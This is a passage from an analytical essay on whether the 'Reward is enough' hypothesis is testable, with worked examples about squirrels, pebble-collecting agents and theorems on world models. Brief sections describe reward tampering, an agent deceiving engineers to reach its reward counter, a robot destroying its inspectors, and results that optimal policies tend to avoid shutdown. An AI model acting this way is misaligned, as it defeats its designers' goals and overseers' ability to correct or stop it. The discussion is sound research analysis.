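The comparison with the psychologist B. F. Skinner is closer. Skinner put rats in a box with a bar that released a food pellet when they pressed it. He called the pellet a reinforcer because it made the rats press more often, and in *Verbal Behavior* (1957) he applied the same vocabulary to human speech. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Chomsky objected that this use made the vocabulary meaningless. In Skinner's examples, a writer is reinforced by readers centuries later, and a person may find it reinforcing to "hear" their own name when nobody has said it. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" now meant only that X wants or likes Y.

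Roitblat illustrates this objection with a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", supposedly because they had been rewarded for saying it when some feature of the painting was present. In Chomsky's review, the example is about stimuli rather than rewards. Skinner attributed the remark to subtle properties of the painting, but he could just as easily have attributed "Tilted" or "Hideous" to other properties. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote. The same objection applies to any reward that a theorist identifies only after seeing the behaviour.

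Psychologists had already noticed the problem in the law of effect, the principle that reinforcement strengthens the behaviour it follows. If a reinforcer is defined as whatever strengthens behaviour, the law is a tautology. Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, proposed identifying a reinforcer in one situation and using it to predict learning in another. If a pellet makes a rat press a bar, it should also make the rat turn towards pellets in a maze, and this prediction might be false. Chomsky also accepted that the claim that learning *requires* reinforcement could be substantive, provided that people can identify reinforcers without looking at what the animal learned.

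For artificial agents, the reward can be identified independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain. AlphaZero's designers fixed its reward of +1 for a win before it played a move. Whether this is possible for animals is less clear. Silver and colleagues list satiation, survival time, freedom from pain and reproductive success as rewards a squirrel might maximise. They expect all of these to produce similar abilities, but they don't explain how to find out which, if any, a squirrel actually maximises.

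Silver and colleagues distinguish their view from behaviourism by noting that a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even Skinner's radical behaviourism allowed for internal states but treated them as secondary. Neither point affects the charge of circularity, because a theorist can invent a reward after the fact just as easily whether or not the agent has an internal state. Behaviourists also dispute whether Chomsky's criticism was fair to Skinner. Palmer (2006), in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, accuses Chomsky of seriously misunderstanding the place of Skinner's work in science. Even if Palmer is right, it would still be a mistake to explain behaviour by reinforcers that nobody can identify independently of that behaviour.

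Roitblat's comparison with biology comes from Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who in 1979 criticised the assumption that every feature of an organism is an adaptation. They pointed to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular surfaces where its arches meet. The builders decorated the spandrels, but these were an unavoidable result of using arches, not the reason for using them.

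Some mental abilities could be spandrels, or by-products of other abilities. A brain that needs language to obtain food and allies might also be able to compose sonnets, even if sonnets never bring it any reward. The ability would then result from maximising reward without serving it, whereas Silver and colleagues hypothesise that the abilities of intelligence serve reward. They don't discuss how to tell the two cases apart, which leaves a gap in their explanation of why abilities exist.

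It does not show that such explanations are untestable. Gould and Lewontin also discussed the theory that Aztec human sacrifice was a response to a shortage of meat. As Roitblat recounts, other protein was readily available. Only privileged people, who already had enough food, ate the victims, and they ate only certain parts. These facts count heavily against the theory. A believer in adaptation would make the general view untestable only by replacing each failed explanation with another and never counting the failures against that view.

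### Abilities that the environment demands

Silver and colleagues anticipated the objection that a suitable reward can encode any behaviour, and they agreed that it can. They cite the economist Gérard Debreu, who proved in 1954 that a numerical function can represent a preference ordering if the ordering is complete, transitive and continuous. His theorem therefore covers consistent preferences, not all behaviour. They are still right that a suitable reward can encode any behaviour, as the tailored reward shows.

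"Reward is enough" answers that its claim is "much stronger", namely that abilities "will implicitly arise" from pursuing pragmatic goals such as food or cleanliness. "Implicitly" matters here because a reward for eating nuts does not specify memory. If pursuing that reward requires memory, this is an empirical finding about foraging for nuts in the woods.

Silver and colleagues seem to undermine this answer when they write that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its reward, then "any abilities that are repeatedly demanded by its environment must ultimately be produced". The strength of this claim depends on what "demanded" and "improve" mean.

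An environment can be said to demand an ability for a return of *v* if every policy with an expected return of at least *v* has that ability. An agent with such a return then has the ability by definition. The same would be true in an environment that demanded only standing still.

Suppose instead that "demanded" means "needed for the best possible return". The sentence is then false, as the squirrel with one autumn nut shows. Without memory, it earns 1 by eating the nut and 0.54 on average by burying it. Imagine that it learns over the years to bury less often, so that in year *n* it eats the nut with probability 1 − 1/*n*. Its expected return is

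(1 − 1/n) × 1 + (1/n) × 0.54 = 1 − 0.46/n.

The squirrel's return rises from 0.54 in year 1 to 0.77 in year 2 and about 0.95 in year 10. It rises every year forever but never exceeds 1, and the squirrel never acquires the memory that the best policy needs.

A defender could reply that "continually adjust" means improving until no better policy remains. That reading makes the sentence true, but it assumes that the agent learns successfully, which the learning claim was supposed to predict.

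None of these readings makes the sentence evidence for the hypothesis. But the answer to the triviality objection still holds, because definitions alone don't settle the demand claim or the learning claim. Similarly, the paper remarks that maximising reward will produce social intelligence if an environment requires it. That conditional is nearly trivial, but whether an environment does require social intelligence is a substantive question.

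### Three faults that critics call unfalsifiability

Critics who call a hypothesis unfalsifiable may mean that it is true by definition, that it claims only that something exists, or that adjustable assumptions protect it from counterevidence. These faults differ in how serious they are and how they could be fixed.

One can check whether a claim is true by definition by trying to describe an agent, an environment and a reward for which it would fail. There is no such case for the representation claim if the reward can be anything at all. The demand claim would also be true by definition if a "rich" environment meant one that demands intelligence. Silver and colleagues avoid this by comparing rich environments to the natural world, although the comparison is loose.

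Karl Popper, the philosopher who proposed falsifiability as the mark of science, explained in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) why purely existential claims cannot be falsified. In his example, one white raven would refute "all ravens are black" and verify "there are non-black ravens". No number of black ravens refutes the existential claim, because a white one may be somewhere nobody has looked. Popper did not consider such claims meaningless, and this one is true. Limiting the search makes such a claim testable, as in "there is a non-black raven in this cage".

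The learning claim is close to purely existential. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that performs well at maximising reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". If the claim means only that some algorithm would acquire general intelligence from reward, then the failure of any one algorithm would not refute it, because there would be others to try. One success would verify it, if people agreed on what counts as general intelligence and that the agent had acquired it from reward.

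"Reward is enough" makes a slightly stronger conjecture, about what "powerful" reinforcement learning agents will do in practice, but it gives no measure of power. If an agent counts as powerful only once it has become intelligent, the conjecture is true by definition. To make it testable, one would have to specify the algorithm, the environment, the reward and the amount of experience. For example, one could predict that AlphaZero's learning algorithm, after a billion steps in a particular simulated wood, will find nuts hidden by snow more often than it would by chance.

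**Adjustable assumptions.** The hypothesis implies nothing about a particular agent without further assumptions about the agent, its environment and its reward. When a prediction fails, a defender can give up one of these assumptions and keep the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues leave room to adjust all of them:

- If an agent fails to learn an ability, its algorithm may not have been powerful enough. If it has an ability that it never had the chance to learn, the ability may be innate. The paper states that a reward-maximising agent will contain innate knowledge "whenever required" and that the demand for such knowledge "cannot be operationalised".
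- If an agent succeeds without an ability, the environment may not have been rich enough.
- If an animal passes up a reward, it may have been pursuing a different one.

Glukhov describes several ways to rescue the hypothesis from apparent counterexamples. To explain innovators who make no money, a defender can add "calling" and "personal fulfillment" to their rewards. If reproductive success fails to explain how organisms evolved, they can propose resource consumption or the success of genes as the reward instead. If a kitchen robot might destroy the kitchen, they can add the missing prohibitions to the reward, the environment or the robot's innate knowledge.

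Glukhov objects that someone intelligent has to supply these prohibitions for the robot and revise them whenever the household gains a child or a pet. How much this damages the hypothesis depends on what the additions contain. A penalty for broken glasses doesn't specify how to recognise or handle a glass, so those abilities would still have to arise implicitly. But if the designer had to add a rule for every object and occasion, the reward would resemble a tailored one, which merely lists the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

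An episode in Chomsky's review shows how to tell a good adjustment to a theory from a bad one. Some psychologists held that animals learn only when a reward reduces a drive such as hunger. Hugh Blodgett let rats explore a maze without any reward. When he introduced food, their errors fell markedly compared with those of rats that had not explored, so they seemed to have learned the maze without reducing their hunger. Defenders replied that exploring had reduced an exploratory drive.

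If Blodgett's result were the only evidence for this drive, the reply would be worthless. The psychologist J. S. Brown said that an ingenious theorist could probably always find "some fragment of fear, insecurity, frustration, or whatever" that the animal's behaviour had reduced. Chomsky answered that an equally ingenious person could defend phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released.

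But an exploratory drive also implies that the chance to explore should reward other kinds of learning, and experiments confirmed this. Rats learned to choose the arm of a simple maze that led to a more complex one. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when the only reward was 30 seconds of looking out of a window. Chomsky cites these results against the view that learning requires drive reduction. They also support curiosity in the way Meehl asked for, because it works as a reward in more than one situation. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later judged whether a research programme was progressing largely by new predictions of this kind.

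Blodgett's rat experiment does not contradict the reward-is-enough hypothesis. An animal that will need food later can benefit from learning a maze now, and Silver and colleagues accept that an agent can learn from other signals as long as this helps it obtain reward later. The experiment is evidence against the narrower view that animals learn only when they are rewarded.

The following table shows which faults affect each claim.

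| Claim | True by definition? | Purely existential? | Protected by adjustable assumptions? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation claim | Yes, if the reward may be anything | It asserts that a suitable reward exists, but a proof settles the matter | It needs no protection while the reward is free | Nothing, unless the allowed rewards are limited |
| Demand claim | Only if "rich" means "requiring intelligence" | No, it covers every policy with a high return | Partly, by "rich" and "typically" | A high return without the ability, in an environment and for a reward fixed beforehand |
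| Learning claim | Only if "powerful" means "able to become intelligent" | Yes, if any future algorithm may count | Heavily, by "powerful", "complex" and innate knowledge | Failure by a named algorithm within a stated amount of experience |

The demand claim is the most testable because it is universal, while the learning claim is existential. It covers every policy that earns a high return for a given reward in a given environment, so one such policy that lacks the ability refutes it for that reward and environment. Silver and colleagues claim only that rich environments "typically" demand the abilities, so a single counterexample would not refute the general claim, but counterexamples in a large share of environments chosen in advance would.

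### How economists made utility testable

Economists faced a similar problem with the claim that people maximise utility, a number that represents how much they want each option. If utility can be anything, every purchase maximises it. Glukhov's criminals show how the claim can become testable. Suppose a man earns 15,000 a year from crime and turns down a job paying 25,000. A defender can say that the excitement of crime is worth at least 10,000 a year to him. This fits his choice, but it also implies that he should not accept the same job at 20,000 if his tastes stay the same.

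Paul Samuelson began to develop this idea in 1938 as the theory of revealed preference. A shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, she reveals a strict preference, because she could have bought it and something more. In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved which finite lists of purchases are consistent with maximising utility. In the modern form of his theorem, a utility function for which more is better fits all the purchases if and only if no chain of revealed preferences that includes a strict one leads from a basket back to itself.

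Suppose that two people shop in two different weeks:

| Shopper | Week 1: an apple costs 1, a loaf costs 2 | Week 2: an apple costs 2, a loaf costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 apples and 1 loaf, costing 5 | 1 apple and 3 loaves, costing 5 |
| Ben | 1 apple and 3 loaves, costing 7 | 3 apples and 1 loaf, costing 7 |

Ben's purchases fail the test. In week 1 he bought 1 apple and 3 loaves when he could have bought 3 apples and 1 loaf for 5 and had 2 left over, so he reveals a strict preference for 1 apple and 3 loaves. In week 2 he bought 3 apples and 1 loaf when he could have bought 1 apple and 3 loaves for 5, again with 2 left over, so he reveals the opposite preference. If more is better, no fixed utility function fits both choices.

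Ann passes, because in each week she spent only 5, and the basket she bought in the other week would have cost 7. One utility function that fits her purchases is the smaller of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b*, where *a* is the number of apples and *b* the number of loaves. Both of her baskets have a utility of 5. In week 1, a basket costs *a* + 2*b*, so its utility is never more than its cost, and nothing she could buy for 5 has a higher utility. The same is true in week 2, when a basket costs 2*a* + *b*.

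The test has to assume that more is better, because otherwise a constant utility would fit Ben's purchases too, just as a constant reward makes every policy optimal. Prices also have to change between the weeks. Ben fails the test because each basket was the cheaper one in the week when he bought the other, which would be impossible if prices stayed the same. The test also assumes that tastes are stable. A defender can always claim that Ben's tastes changed between the weeks, but without independent evidence, this is another adjustable assumption.

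A similar test could apply to animals. Suppose a squirrel's reward depends only on the food it eats and is the same in every wood. If the squirrel strictly prefers acorns to hazelnuts in one wood and hazelnuts to acorns in another, when its hunger and the effort required are the same, no such reward fits its behaviour. The test cannot rule out a reward that may depend on the squirrel's whole history, because such a reward can favour different nuts in different woods.

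The axioms in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* also constrain preferences between histories, and a person's goals may violate them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the reward hypothesis to the economists' hypothesis that people maximise expected utility, and describes both as ways to organise thinking about goals. The reward hypothesis is not empty, because, as the paper also notes, it excludes incomparable and incommensurable goals, such as two values that a person can neither rank nor trade off against each other.

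However, consistency is much easier to achieve than intelligence. A program that spends its whole budget on apples every week passes Afriat's test, with the number of apples as its utility. Such restrictions therefore give the representation claim some content, but only about consistency. To learn anything about intelligence, we need to fix a reward and an environment in advance and ask what abilities an agent needs to earn a high return.

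### Rewards that only the agent has

Chen (2026) makes a version of the complaint about testability in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. Chen compares six definitions of intelligence, looking for one that applies to both humans and machines, and judges maximising reward to be among the simplest. But this definition faces a dilemma over whether the reward is external, like a treat or a score, or internal, like the release of dopamine in the brain.

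External rewards are easy to measure but may not be what the agent is trying to maximise. In a puzzle game, for example, a machine may be built to maximise its score while a person gives up some points to enjoy the game more, so comparing their scores would be unfair to the person. Internal rewards avoid this problem, but a person's total internal reward is hard to measure or convert into the units of a machine's. Chen concludes that internal rewards "lack testability" and can only explain observations after the fact.

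Chen also argues that external rewards favour greedy agents. In the marshmallow experiment, children who waited received more marshmallows, and people tend to regard waiting as more intelligent, but a greedy child maximises reward at every moment. This objection fails if the agent maximises return, which adds up rewards over time and favours the patient child unless it discounts later rewards heavily. Chen replies that a good total does not show foresight, since a child might have waited by mistake. Repeating the experiment can address this, because a child who waited by mistake half the time would wait ten times in a row in only about one in a thousand series of ten (1/2¹⁰).

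The dilemma is a serious problem for a definition meant to rank humans and machines on one scale. Silver and colleagues can claim that abilities serve reward without such a scale, because they do not have to compare a squirrel's satiation with a robot's cleanliness score. But they need some evidence of what an animal's reward is, apart from the behaviour that the reward is supposed to explain.

Hunger can be measured, though imperfectly, without looking at the behavior it is supposed to explain. Skinner measured a rat's drive by the hours since it had last eaten, and an experimenter could vary those hours for a squirrel and predict how hard it would search for its buried nuts. Chomsky points out that motivation matches deprivation only in the simplest cases, and cites what the psychologist Donald Hebb called the salted-nut phenomenon, in which eating one nut makes people want another. An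 innovator's sense of calling is harder to measure. Until someone can detect it without looking at whether the person goes on innovating, using it to explain innovation is circular.

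## Whether maximising a simple reward requires intelligence

To test the demand claim, we first have to say what counts as doing well on a reward.

For a given environment and reward, let V\* be the best expected return that any policy achieves. The environment and reward require an ability at margin *m* if every policy with expected return of at least V\* − *m* has that ability. The definition of the ability must not mention reward, or the claim becomes circular again.

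An equivalent test is often easier to apply. Let W be the best expected return of any policy that lacks the ability. The environment then demands the ability at every margin smaller than V\* − W, the least expected return an agent can lose by lacking it.

For example, the squirrel that finds a nut under one of five trees can eat it for a reward of 1 or bury it there for a winter reward worth 2.7 after discounting, so V\* is 2.7. A squirrel without memory can only dig under the same tree in winter, whatever happened in autumn. Its best policy is to bury the nut if it finds it under that tree and eat it otherwise, which gives an expected return of 1/5 × 2.7 + 4/5 × 1 = 1.34. The squirrel therefore needs memory to come within any margin smaller than 1.36 of V\*.

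The memory required also depends on the margin allowed below the best return. A squirrel that can remember enough to choose among *k* trees in winter can bury the nuts it finds under those trees and eat the rest, for a return of 1 + 0.34*k*. To come within 0.3 of the best return, it must be able to choose among all five trees. To come within 1, it needs to choose among only three, and to come within 1.5, it needs no memory. A wider margin admits more policies, so the list of abilities they all share can only shrink or stay the same.

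### The agent that collects pebbles

Silver and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward of +1 each time it collects a round pebble. They write that the agent may need to classify, handle and store pebbles, find its way to pebble beaches and understand how tides move pebbles. To collect more, it may need to persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent technologies or build a corporation.

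"Reward is enough" gives no quantities, so the table uses invented ones for an agent that works for ten years and does not discount future reward. They are based on the assumption that each ability is useless without the ones above it.

| What the agent can do | Most pebbles it can collect |
|---|---|
| Recognise pebbles and pick them up | 100,000 |
| Also predict tides and travel between beaches | 300,000 |
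| Also persuade people to help | 10 million |
| Also quarry rock and shape it by machine | 1 billion |

An agent that must get at least half of the best return needs every ability in the table. If it needs only 0.5% of the best return, it must collect 5 million pebbles, which requires helpers but not a quarry. At 0.02%, it must collect 200,000 pebbles and can do so without helpers. At 0.005%, it needs only 50,000, which it can collect by spending ten years on one beach. In this example, the harder abilities are still needed when the agent may fall far short of the best return, because each of them multiplies the return.

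In the real world, nobody knows the best possible return. If some policy could turn most of the Earth's crust into round pebbles, no human business would come within any reasonable margin of the best possible return. Stating a specific return is therefore more practical than stating a margin, as in "collecting more than 10 million pebbles in ten years requires machines".

The table also depends on the assumption that one ability can't replace another. An agent that could build robots might not need to persuade anyone. If robots and helpers collected equally many pebbles, the agent would need only one of these abilities, and either would be enough. Glukhov's kitchen robot, which keeps the kitchen clean by destroying every source of mess, similarly uses violence instead of social skill. Whether it is a counterexample depends on how the robot receives its reward. Silver and colleagues suggest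 in a footnote that a person could judge cleanliness by occasional inspection, and a robot that destroyed its inspectors might receive no reward.

Whether maximising a reward requires intelligence depends as much on the discount factor, γ, as on the reward. Suppose that gathering pebbles by hand yields 10,000 a year, while building a business yields nothing for ten years and then a million a year forever. With a yearly γ of 0.9, gathering has a discounted return of 10,000/(1 − 0.9) = 100,000, and the business has one of 0.9¹⁰ × 1,000,000/(1 − 0.9), or about 3.5 million. With a γ of 0.5, the returns are 20,000 for gathering and less than 2,000 for the business. The business is the better choice only if γ is above about 0.63. An agent with a low γ can therefore maximise the same reward in the same environment with far fewer abilities.

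### Why the same abilities might serve many rewards

Silver and colleagues claim that intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward. They expect that a kitchen robot that maximised a healthy-eating index or its user's approval, instead of cleanliness, would still need to perceive, move around and handle objects. They make the same prediction for other habitats, bodies and climates.

The hypothesis gets much of its content from the claim that different rewards demand the same abilities in the same environment. If an animal in a snowy wood needs memory whether its reward is satiation, survival or reproductive success, that need must come from the wood rather than from any one reward. The hypothesis therefore makes a claim about the environment that could be false.

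A biologist may not need to find out what an animal's reward is to predict some of its abilities. If nearly every reward a squirrel might plausibly have requires memory, then a squirrel that does well by its own reward should have memory, whichever reward that is.

One could test robustness by listing some rewards in advance and working out how much an agent would lose on each without the ability. In the five-tree example, suppose that a squirrel survives the winter only if it digs up a nut. With memory it always survives, and without memory it survives at most one time in five, so a reward for survival requires memory at every margin below 0.8. If the reward is instead for keeping warm, or for avoiding the pain of digging in frozen ground, the squirrel doesn't need memory because it can stay in its nest. Two of the four rewards, food and survival, therefore require memory.

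Silver and colleagues include minimising pain among the rewards they expect to produce a squirrel's abilities. In a real wood they may be right, because starvation and predators hurt too, and a squirrel that never leaves its nest will starve. Unlike the five-tree example, a rich environment could connect these goals, so that an agent can't stay warm or free of pain for long without also feeding itself and staying alive. The abilities it develops would then depend less on the choice of reward.

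However, the share of rewards that require a given ability depends on which rewards are listed. Anyone could lower it by adding a thousand rewards for staying in the nest. "Many rewards" or "most rewards" therefore means little until someone specifies which rewards to count and how to weight them.

### Rewards that are easy to satisfy

Some rewards can be maximised with almost no intelligence, even in a rich environment. If the pebble agent receives +1 for its first pebble and nothing for any other, it can maximise its return by picking up one pebble.

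A reward that the agent must keep earning is a less clear case. Suppose the agent gets +1 for each day it holds a pebble. A simple agent that grips its pebble tightly might lose it to thieves or storms on one day in 1,000. A cleverer agent that anticipates thieves and storms might lose it on one day in 100,000. The best policy needs foresight, but the simple agent comes within 0.1% of the best return without it. If the reward were instead for each new pebble, an agent without foresight would fall much further short of the best return, because there are always more pebbles to collect.

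Silver and colleagues' main example, satiation, also has a maximum, since a full squirrel gains nothing from another nut. Maximising it requires intelligence only where staying full is hard. In a wood with plenty of food all year, a squirrel could stay close to the maximum with little planning, and many simple organisms thrive without anything people would call intelligence. Such cases refute the demand claim only if they are common, because the claim is about what rich environments "typically" demand.

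### Agents that seize control of their reward

An agent may also be able to interfere with its reward signal, which researchers call reward tampering or wireheading. Suppose the pebble agent learns to trigger its own counter 1,000 times a second. Over ten years it would receive about 315 billion in reward, while the best pebble collector in the table receives 1 billion, or about 0.3% as much. Even at a margin of 99%, the agent would no longer need any skill with pebbles.

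Silver and colleagues define reward as a number that the agent observes, produced by a signal in the environment. By that definition, the agent that triggers its counter is maximising reward very well, even though it isn't collecting pebbles.

Whether this agent needs intelligence depends on how hard tampering is. If the counter has an exposed button, the agent only needs to press it. If the counter is inside a locked case and engineers repair any damage, the agent may have to understand its own machinery, make plans and deceive people. It would then still need intelligence, though not the skills its designers wanted. Tampering is a clear counterexample to the demand claim only when it is easy.

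Tampering doesn't always make the original task unnecessary either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied simulated agents with two sources of reward. In one task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned up to 1 for succeeding, and the reward was larger if it finished sooner. It also had needs to explore, grasp objects and open doors. These needs usually grew over time, and the agent was rewarded for relieving them. An extra action reset all three to zero. Metoyer classes using this action as tampering with the input to the reward function, a category taken from the AI researcher Tom Everitt and colleagues. Showing a pebble counter's camera a photograph of pebbles would be another example.

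Metoyer limited what tampering could earn by making the reward for relief equal to the fall in a total drive *D*, the sum of the squares of the three needs. Each need started at 0.5, so *D* started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode of *T* steps add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Since *D* can't be negative, the total is at most 0.75, with or without discounting. An agent that never completes the task therefore can't earn more than this, however often it tampers.

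Metoyer then searched 200 sampled layouts of each of two environments for ways to complete the task. With the reset action available, and needs growing at the rates used to train agents with that action, every layout had a solution that returned at least 1.46. The environments therefore demand completing the task at any margin up to about 0.7. The best solutions from this search reset the needs once or twice and still reached the goal.

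This calculation came after the experiments, and it assumes that the agent sees the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a small area. An agent may also fail to learn what its reward requires. In the key-and-door task, a standard learning algorithm succeeded in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. The example relies on a cap on the reward for relief and on a task reward that the agent can't tamper with, and the pebble agent's reward has neither.

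### Lookup tables and limited capacity

Another objection to the demand claim is that a lookup table could list the best action for every possible history. An agent that followed the table would get the best return without reasoning.

Such an agent would still have memory, because it must keep a record of its history to find the right row. It would also have any ability that we define purely by behaviour, since it would dig in the right places. But if planning means comparing possible futures before acting, it doesn't plan. A suitable table exists in principle for any environment and reward, so if the definition covered every conceivable policy, no environment would demand planning in this sense.

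Silver and colleagues don't mention lookup tables, but they insist that agents have limited capacity, which gives them an answer. The definition of a demanded ability should then cover only policies that an agent of a given capacity can carry out, and V\* should be the best return that any of those policies achieves.

This excludes lookup tables in all but the smallest environments, because a table needs an entry for every possible sequence of observations. If each observation is a single yes or no, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 300 observations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A squirrel would need a far larger table, since it observes much more than one yes or no at a time, for years.

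An agent with limited capacity can't store a separate response for every situation, so it has to treat many situations alike. This supports the claim that rich environments demand generalisation. Silver and colleagues give the example of a fruit-eating animal that may encounter a new tree every day. But a large set of good habits also treats many situations alike, so ruling out a lookup table doesn't show that the agent must plan. An environment demands planning only if no set of habits within the agent's capacity earns a high enough return.

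Limited capacity can also remove the need for an ability. If a squirrel's brain can't store a memory of the burial, its best possible return in the five-tree example is 1.34, and always digging under the same tree is part of an optimal policy. Small-brained animals in a rich environment may therefore need few of the abilities on the paper's list to do as well as their brains allow.

### What competence at many goals requires

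*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that one ability, modelling the world, is necessary for any agent that can pursue many different goals in one environment, whatever its internal design. A world model here is an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

Their goals are either sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or choices between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

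The proof shows how to infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that digging at a certain spot turns up a nut 30% of the time. Someone gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: by finding a nut at most *r* times in 100 digs there, or by finding a nut more than *r* times. The agent has to commit to one of these at the start. When *r* is small, an optimal agent bets on finding more than *r* nuts. As *r* increases, it switches to the other bet at about *r* = 30, which reveals the 30% probability.

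An agent that sometimes fails may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that for any depth above 1, its policy still determines an estimate P̂ of each probability with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With *P* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when *n* = 101 and about 0.007 when *n* = 10,001. The agent's model can miss rare events, because when *P* = 0.001 and *n* = 101, the bound is nearly 0.005, about five times the probability itself.

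If all goals concern only the next state, the agent doesn't need such a model. It has to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired state, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its policy doesn't narrow down these probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, agents were trained on random experience, and their policies yielded fairly accurate models of the environment. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the models' average error still fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

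The theorem assumes a finite, unchanging environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always sees the full state. It also assumes that the agent doesn't randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and agents that randomise, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model.

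Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorem would also hold for a lookup table with an entry for every history and goal. It therefore supports the claim that an agent needs knowledge, which "Reward is enough" defines as information inside the agent, but not the claim that it needs to plan.

The theorem also concerns many goals, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns one reward. Silver and colleagues expect a single reward in a rich environment to require many subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing. If these subgoals were varied and deep enough, the theorem might apply to an agent with one reward. It would be easier to apply because the proof needs competence at only *n* goals, not all of them. But those goals are bets on how often an action will succeed, and a squirrel can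 eat well without being able to win every such bet. To maximise a single reward, an agent may only need to know that one spot is better than another, as with one-step goals.

### How much one optimal policy reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider a single known reward instead of many goals. They calculate how much someone who knows nothing about an environment learns about it from being told that a particular policy is optimal there for that reward. In an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, the answer is exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits, which is also the number of bits needed to write down the policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, this is 200 bits.

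To represent ignorance, they treat all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. The proof then has two main steps:

1. Take any two policies. In each state where they differ, swap the effects of the two actions they choose. This turns every environment in which one policy is optimal into an environment in which the other is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments.
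2. Show that ties for the best policy almost never occur, in the sense that they have probability zero. The *mⁿ* policies then divide the environments into *mⁿ* equal parts. Learning which policy is optimal reduces the possibilities to one part, which gives log₂ *mⁿ* = *n* log₂ *m* bits.

Like the hypothesis, the result concerns a single reward, and it holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. It covers discounted returns, average rewards and, with a minor condition, total rewards over a fixed time.

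But the information is about the environment as a whole and doesn't correspond to any particular ability. Knowing that a policy is optimal conveys 200 bits whether the policy is intricate or takes the same action in every state, so the agent itself may be very simple. The 200 bits also don't amount to much of a world model, since the environment has 100 × 4 × 99 = 39,600 independent transition probabilities.

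Harwood and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state, has no memory and never randomises, and they leave near-optimal policies to future work. But their swapping argument also covers policies whose return is within a given margin of the best. The swap leaves the best return unchanged, so each policy comes within the margin in an equal share of environments. If an average of *K* policies come within the margin, learning that a particular policy is one of them gives *n* log₂ *m* − log₂ *K* bits. With 2²⁰⁰ policies, that is 150 bits if *K* = 2⁵⁰, and zero if the margin is wide enough to admit every policy.

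### What optimal policies share across most rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines what it means for a pattern to hold for most reward functions. It considers every way of shuffling a reward function's values among the states. A pattern holds for most reward functions if, whichever one we start from, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the pattern as favour its opposite.

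Suppose an agent reaches a fork in a path. The left branch leads to one place and the right branch leads to a choice of three. The agent will stay wherever it ends up, and it maximises its average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four places. Going left is optimal only in the 6 assignments that put the 4 on the left, so the agent should go right in the other 18.

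Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, then, under certain conditions on the environment, most rewards favour the action with more options. If an agent maximises average reward and could settle in several other states instead, most rewards also favour avoiding any state it cannot leave, such as being shut down or, in the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost.

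These results aren't true by definition. In one of the paper's examples, an action that leaves more options open is a detour, and it has only a one-third chance of being optimal if each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The theorems also assume that the environment is finite, that the agent sees all of it, and that the agent's policy is optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later presentation of the theory, extends it to learned policies.

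These theorems compare policies across rewards, with each policy maximising a single reward. They are the formal results closest to the claim that many different rewards have similar requirements. But shuffling gives rewards that nobody would choose the same weight as any others. If we shuffle a reward for collecting pebbles among all possible states of a beach, nearly every version rewards an arbitrary set of unrelated states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be much more likely than others in practice.

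The theorems also concern what the agent does, such as staying alive and keeping its options open, rather than the abilities it needs to do it. But an agent in Pac-Man can't survive for long without noticing the ghosts and reacting to their movements. If most rewards favour survival, and survival in a given environment requires perception and foresight, then most rewards may require them there too. The first premise has been proved for small idealised environments. The second would have to be established separately for each environment, because it depends on how dangerous the environment is and how much an agent loses by being careless.

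## How much experience learning from reward needs

Where a high return requires memory or foresight, an agent still has to acquire them. The learning claim is that it will do so in practice through trial and error, and a common form of the evidence objection is that this takes far too many trials. Sample efficiency measures how much experience an agent needs, in steps or episodes in the environment. It doesn't count computation, so a sample-efficient agent may still use a huge amount of it.

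### The cost of learning every state separately

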